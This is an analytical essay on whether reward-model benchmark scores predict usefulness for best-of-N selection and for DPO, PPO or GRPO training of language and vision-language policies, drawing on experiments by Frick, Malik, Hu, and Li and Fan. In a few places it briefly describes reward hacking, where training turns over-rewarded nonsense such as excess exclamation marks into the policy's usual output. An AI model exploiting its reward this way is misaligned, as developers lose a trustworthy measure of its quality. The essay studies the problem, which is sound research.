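Both scorers give the right answer the higher score, so they do equally well in best-of-2 selection, which fails only when both samples are wrong. They differ as training rewards. Under the objective that DPO starts from, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the score and β is the strength of the drift penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With β at 0.5, training on scorer A multiplies the odds of the right answer by exp(2), or about 7.4. Training on scorer B multiplies them by only exp(0.04), or about 1.04, which barely changes the policy.

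If B's scores were this close together on every prompt, the developer could simply lower β to 0.01 and get the same 88%. But B may have wide gaps elsewhere. If it scores one style of greeting 0.5 higher than another, the lower penalty would multiply the odds of that greeting by exp(50), and the policy would use it almost every time. GRPO removes the scale of the scores, so both scorers would have the same effect on the mugs. How much B's narrow gaps matter therefore depends on the training algorithm, and B's accuracy doesn't measure them. Malik and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Razin and colleagues, which found that both a reward model's accuracy and the variance of its scores for a policy's outputs affect training.

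Benchmark pairs may also differ from the pairs a judge sees in training, where all the answers usually come from one policy. In Multimodal RewardBench 2, both responses come from the same model in 57.4% of pairs. Hu and colleagues found that judges did worse on these pairs when the responses mixed text and images, as they did with generated images. On the mixed responses, GPT-5 scored 69.4% on pairs from the same model, against 82.1% on pairs from different models. The pattern didn't hold for reasoning, where Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on pairs from the same model (70.5% against 65.4%).

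Finally, the benchmark stays fixed while training changes the policy. Suppose a scorer gives a very high reward to a kind of nonsense that the starting policy writes once in 10,000 answers. A benchmark with 1,000 pairs will probably contain no examples of it, and one example would lower accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. Reinforcement learning can make that nonsense the policy's usual answer, as happened with the exclamation marks in Yang's experiment.

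### Picking the best of several answers

The evidence that benchmark scores predict usefulness comes mainly from best-of-N tests. Li and colleagues had two open VLMs each write eight answers to every question in MMMU-Pro, a difficult test of academic questions about images. Six judges then compared the answers in pairs and picked the best ones. Judges that were more accurate on VL-RewardBench produced larger improvements. The best of them, GPT-4o, raised the accuracy of LLaVA-OneVision-7B from 35.7% to 52.5%.

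Hu's team ran a similar test on the benchmark's four tasks, using seven judges and both a stronger and a weaker base model for each task. Each judge chose among eight candidates in a knockout tournament. With GPT-5 as the judge, the image generator FLUX improved from 73% to 79% on GenAI-Bench, and GPT-4o improved from 32% to 45% on EMMA, a test of reasoning about images. The team did not use GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 as judges because researchers often use them to grade these tests. For the task with mixed text and images, it also removed the benchmark pairs that came from the same source as the downstream test.

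Malik's team worked only with text but compared far more reward models. The language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. The researchers then calculated how well the language model would have done with each of 113 reward models choosing its answers.

| Benchmark | Reward models | Candidates | Correlation with best-of-N results | Rough 95% interval |
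|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench, answers by Qwen2-VL-7B | 6 | 8 | 0.946 | 0.58 to 0.99 |
| VL-RewardBench, answers by LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 6 | 8 | 0.914 | 0.40 to 0.99 |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2, each of four tasks | 7 | 8 | above 0.8 | 0.12 to 0.97 if exactly 0.8 |
| RewardBench 2 (text only) | 113 | 16 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |

The intervals are approximate and assume that the reward models in each test are independent. With six or seven judges, a correlation above 0.8 could reflect anything from a fairly weak relationship to a nearly perfect one. All eight combinations of task and base model in Hu's test gave a correlation above 0.8, which is encouraging, but the same judges took part in all eight, so the results aren't separate confirmations. The text-only result is much more certain, though its interval is probably too narrow because many of the 113 models share a base model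 or training data.

The VL-RewardBench test also has an overlap, because some of the benchmark's reasoning pairs came from MMMU-Pro. A judge that can answer such questions itself will do well on both the benchmark and MMMU-Pro. The correlation may therefore partly reflect the judges' knowledge of academic subjects, which might not help them assess a description of a kitchen table.

More importantly, best-of-N involves no training, so the judge can choose only from what the policy already writes. If the policy gives an answer once in a thousand attempts, eight samples have less than a 1% chance of including it. More samples do put more pressure on the judge. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* tested up to 32, and on a coding test many reward models' choices got worse as the number of candidates grew. Li's team concludes from its correlations that VL-RewardBench can predict how useful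 a judge will be for alignment. Its experiment supports this for selection but doesn't test training.

### What happened when researchers trained the policy

Evan Frick and colleagues ran the training experiment in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* with nine reward models and one policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The policy generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them all. For each reward model, the researchers used the answer it scored highest as the chosen answer and another at a randomly drawn rank as the rejected one, with the same drawn ranks for every reward model. They then trained a copy of the policy on each set of pairs with DPO and put the copies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models' answers. Users cast 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

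| Reward model used | Its accuracy on answers with a known solution | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61% | 1189 |
| None (untrained policy) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 1173 |
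| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | 1172 |

Each Arena score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The 44-point gap between the best and worst trained policies means that users would prefer the best one about 56% of the time. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the untrained one, although the differences are within the margin of error. Of the two InternLM2 models, the larger was more accurate on the answers with known solutions, but its policy scored 31 points lower than the smaller one's.

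Frick's team chose nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench. Among these, the models with higher RewardBench scores tended to train worse policies. The experiment included no reward model with a terrible RewardBench score, so it doesn't show that such a model would train a good policy. Correlations also tend to be unstable when all the models have similar scores.

The experiment is stronger evidence against RewardBench than against pairwise accuracy. Of the several measures the team compared, accuracy on individual human preferences from Chatbot Arena predicted the final scores best, with a correlation of 0.77. Measures of whether a reward model ranked whole chatbots in the right order had almost no predictive value. So the choice of pairs seems to have mattered more than the use of pairwise accuracy. A reward model's results in its weaker categories predicted the final scores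 slightly better still, with a correlation of up to 0.80, perhaps because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area.

These correlations also call for caution. With nine reward models, the 95% interval around 0.77 is roughly 0.22 to 0.95. The researchers also tried many combinations of measure and category, and the highest correlation among many tends to be an overestimate. The preferences and the final votes both came from Chatbot Arena, so the measure may predict popularity there better than it predicts other kinds of improvement.

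The researchers used the scores only to rank each policy's answers, so the size of the score gaps can't explain the results. A scorer like B in the earlier example would have produced the same training pairs as A. Reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves, and Malik's team tested this case with PPO. They trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models, all using the same tokenizer as the policy, and averaged the results over nine tests.

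The starting policy averaged 54.1. Training it with DPO, which uses no separate reward model, had raised the average to 60.3. Among reward models that suited the policy, those with poor RewardBench 2 scores also tended to train worse policies. But those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark all produced policies at about the same level as the DPO version. Within that range, a developer would learn little from the benchmark about how PPO would turn out.

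Some reward models with top benchmark scores did much worse as training rewards. Results fell sharply when the reward model and the policy started from different models, or when the reward model had learned from different prompts than those used in PPO. Even a small difference in starting model could matter. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same base model and differ only in later training, yet reward models built on the Instruct version often failed to improve the Tulu policy. Changing the drift penalty didn't remove the gap, and Malik's team found the same pattern with other benchmarks.

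It isn't clear how far this extends. In Frick's experiment, InternLM2-7B-Reward improved a Llama policy despite belonging to a different model family, perhaps because DPO used only answers that the starting policy had already written. If a mismatch generally does harm in PPO, that would be a problem for prompted closed VLMs, which almost never share a starting point with an open policy. Malik's team advises developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own policy's base model instead of downloading the finished model.

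### Two scorers with the same result

Both training experiments used only text. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, tested how much a benchmark score can leave out when the judge is a VLM. They froze a Qwen3-VL model and trained only a linear score head on one of its middle or upper layers. In the 2-billion-parameter version, the head has only 2,048 parameters. For most training pairs, a program made a worse copy of a web caption, for instance by changing a red fence to a blue one. The team used human preferences only through a benchmark that helped them select the layer. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o.

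The team then sorted the altered captions by how much each change lowered CLIP's image-caption match score. They trained one head on the quarter of pairs with the largest drops and another on the quarter with the smallest.

| Test | One head | The other head |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | 59.7% | 60.3% |
| VL-RewardBench, hallucination | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| VL-RewardBench, reasoning | 63.4% | 56.8% |

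The heads are practically tied on Multimodal RewardBench but differ by 6.4 points on hallucination. With 749 hallucination pairs, that difference is nearly three standard errors if the two results are treated as independent. The gap in reasoning runs the other way, but it comes from only 317 pairs and is less certain. When the team repeated the comparison with a 4-billion-parameter model, the gap was 4.4 points on hallucination and 1.6 on Multimodal RewardBench.

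The mathematics of a linear head helps explain this. Write d for the difference between the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses in a pair. The head is a list of weights, w, and it gets the pair right if w·d is above zero. With a simple penalty on large weights, the best head satisfies

w = (τ/λ) × average of [σ(−τ w·d) d]

where τ and λ are fixed settings and σ(−τ w·d) is the head's estimated probability of getting the pair wrong. The head therefore points towards an average of the training differences, with more weight on the pairs it still finds difficult. Different training pairs can give a different direction. A benchmark records only whether w·d is positive for each of its own pairs, so two heads that point in different directions can get the same score. The team's actual training method doesn't solve this equation exactly, but the results fit it.

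The 6.4-point disagreement is between two benchmarks, though, not between a benchmark and a training result. It is a good reason to report categories separately, because a developer worried about hallucination could have chosen correctly from the VL-RewardBench figures.

Even a category score can mislead. On the safety category of Multimodal RewardBench, the 2-billion-parameter head scored 99.8% and the 8-billion-parameter head 18.7%, although the same recipe produced both. The team traced the gap to response length, since one head tended to score shorter responses higher and the other tended to score longer ones higher. Because of this category, the smaller head had the better overall result (70.8% against 65.9%), although the larger one averaged higher on the other categories used for comparison (65.8% against 60.2%).

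### A scorer retrained on the policy's mistakes

Li, Fan and colleagues also used their scoring heads to pick the best of 16 captions written by a policy. The chosen captions were no more truthful than the policy's default ones, even though the heads ranked a caption above a copy with one planted mistake at least 93% of the time. The mistake lowered the score by only 0.3 to 1.1 standard deviations of the scores within a set of candidates, so other differences between real captions could outweigh it.

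The team then retrained the 2-billion-parameter head on 3,462 pairs of the policy's own outputs. A program called CHAIR labelled the caption pairs by checking whether a caption mentioned objects that weren't in the photo. About 70% of the pairs were answers to questions with known solutions. The table averages the results over two policies and two sets of photos.

| Caption used | Captions that mention an absent object |
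|---|---|
| The policy's default caption | 37.1% |
| Best of 16, chosen by the 8-billion-parameter head before retraining | 39.7% |
| Best of 16, chosen by the retrained head | 32.1% |
| Best of 16, chosen perfectly | 7.7% |

The improvement of about 5 points has a 95% interval of 3.1 to 7.1. The improvement was 4.1 points on photos that the team kept out of the training pairs. The team used CHAIR both to label the captions and to grade the result, so the retrained head may have learned to favour captions that mention fewer objects without being more accurate in other ways.

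On VL-RewardBench, retraining lowered the head's score from 67.9% to 61.5%. According to the paper's abstract, the retrained head scored lower on every reward benchmark, but in the paper's results it scored slightly higher on the reasoning task of Multimodal RewardBench 2 (53.9% against 53.3%). A 4-billion-parameter head that continued from the earlier training improved on VL-RewardBench, from 68.0% to 69.0%. Better selection therefore doesn't require lower benchmark scores.

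The gain also came from selection rather than a better policy. The team did train the policy with DPO, but none of the pairs came from the retrained head. The share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 44.6% to 41.4% with pairs labelled by the checking programs, 39.0% with pairs picked by the 8-billion-parameter head and 41.2% with pairs in random order. Random pairs helped about as much as the checked ones. The 8-billion-parameter head's pairs also made captions 7% shorter, which gives them fewer chances to mention something absent. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown a benefit from the labels.

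The results for image generation are similar. Selecting images with a retrained 8-billion-parameter head raised the share that met a difficult prompt by 5.4 points over random selection, from 76.5%. But fine-tuning the image generator on the selected images produced no clear improvement over fine-tuning it on randomly selected ones.

The paper weakens the case for treating best-of-N as a single, stable test, because which reward model is best can depend on which policy's answers it judges, even when no policy is trained on its scores. On difficult questions answered by an 8-billion-parameter policy, the smaller head chose correctly 77.6% of the time and the larger head 74.0%. With a 2-billion-parameter policy, the larger head was ahead, at 76.2% against 74.2%. An untrained judge that picked the answer to which a VLM gave the highest probability got 76.0% with the larger policy, although it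 scored only 56.9% on VL-RewardBench.

### When the score and the training result disagree

The definitions mostly agree that both kinds of mismatch involve reward models. They disagree about what makes one good.

| Definition | Scores well, trains badly | Scores badly, trains well |
|---|---|---|
| Construction-based | A reward model if it is a trained scorer | A reward model if it is a trained scorer |
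| Functional | A reward model, but a bad one for this policy | A reward model, and a good one for this policy |
| Benchmark entry rule | Qualifies, with a high rank | Qualifies, with a low rank |

The mismatch doesn't affect the construction-based definition, because neither result changes how the network was built. It is a problem for the benchmark-based definition only if accuracy is also taken to measure how good a reward model is. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward would then count as a better reward model than its policy's last place suggests, and Li and Fan's retrained head would count as a worse one than its captions suggest.

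Defining reward models by their success in training would be as awkward as requiring a minimum accuracy. The same scorer could then count as a reward model for a Tulu policy but not for a Llama one, and might stop counting as one if the developer chose a bad learning rate. It seems better to use the functional definition to decide what a reward model is, and to treat "good" as a claim about a particular policy and training method. A benchmark score is then fairly strong evidence about selection and weaker evidence about training.

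There is even less evidence about training on rewards from a prompted VLM. All 26 reward models in the two text experiments were trained rather than prompted, so the results don't show whether GPT-4o's accuracy predicts how well a policy would learn from it. MJ-BENCH did compare closed VLMs as training judges, but it tested only six judges in total, and only for image generation.

### An experiment that would decide it

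Frick's design is a good starting point for a test with VLMs. A team could take about 20 reward models that cover a wide range of benchmark scores, including some pairs with nearly equal scores. The set should contain trained scorers, judges that write out their reasoning, and prompted models, both closed and open. Twenty models would be roughly enough to distinguish a true correlation of 0.8 from one of 0.4, but six or seven would be too few.

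The team would use each reward model to train the same two policies from different model families, with the same prompts and tuning effort. It would need both DPO, which uses only the order of the answers, and GRPO or PPO, where a policy can develop flaws that its first answers didn't contain. That makes 80 runs before any repeats, so the policies would have to be small. The team should also include the untrained policies and copies trained on random preferences, since random pairs did surprisingly well in Li and Fan's test.

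People would compare the policies' answers without knowing which reward model trained which policy, and the policies would also take tests with known solutions. None of the 20 reward models should grade the answers. The team would also run best-of-N with the same reward models and policies, to check whether the reward models that are better at selecting answers also train better policies.

Before the full training runs, the researchers would record three predictors for each reward model: its score on the existing benchmarks, its accuracy on pairs written by the policy to be trained, and the result of a short training run. Repeating some of the full runs with different random seeds would show how accurate any prediction could be, because no benchmark can predict differences that change from one run to the next.

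If existing benchmark scores predicted the results almost as well as a repeated run did, developers could keep choosing reward models from benchmark tables. If accuracy on the policy's own answers predicted them much better, pairwise tests would still be useful, but each developer would need to build one for their own policy. If only the short training run predicted them well, a reward model's benchmark rank would be a poor guide to its value for training, and developers would have to do a trial run before choosing one.
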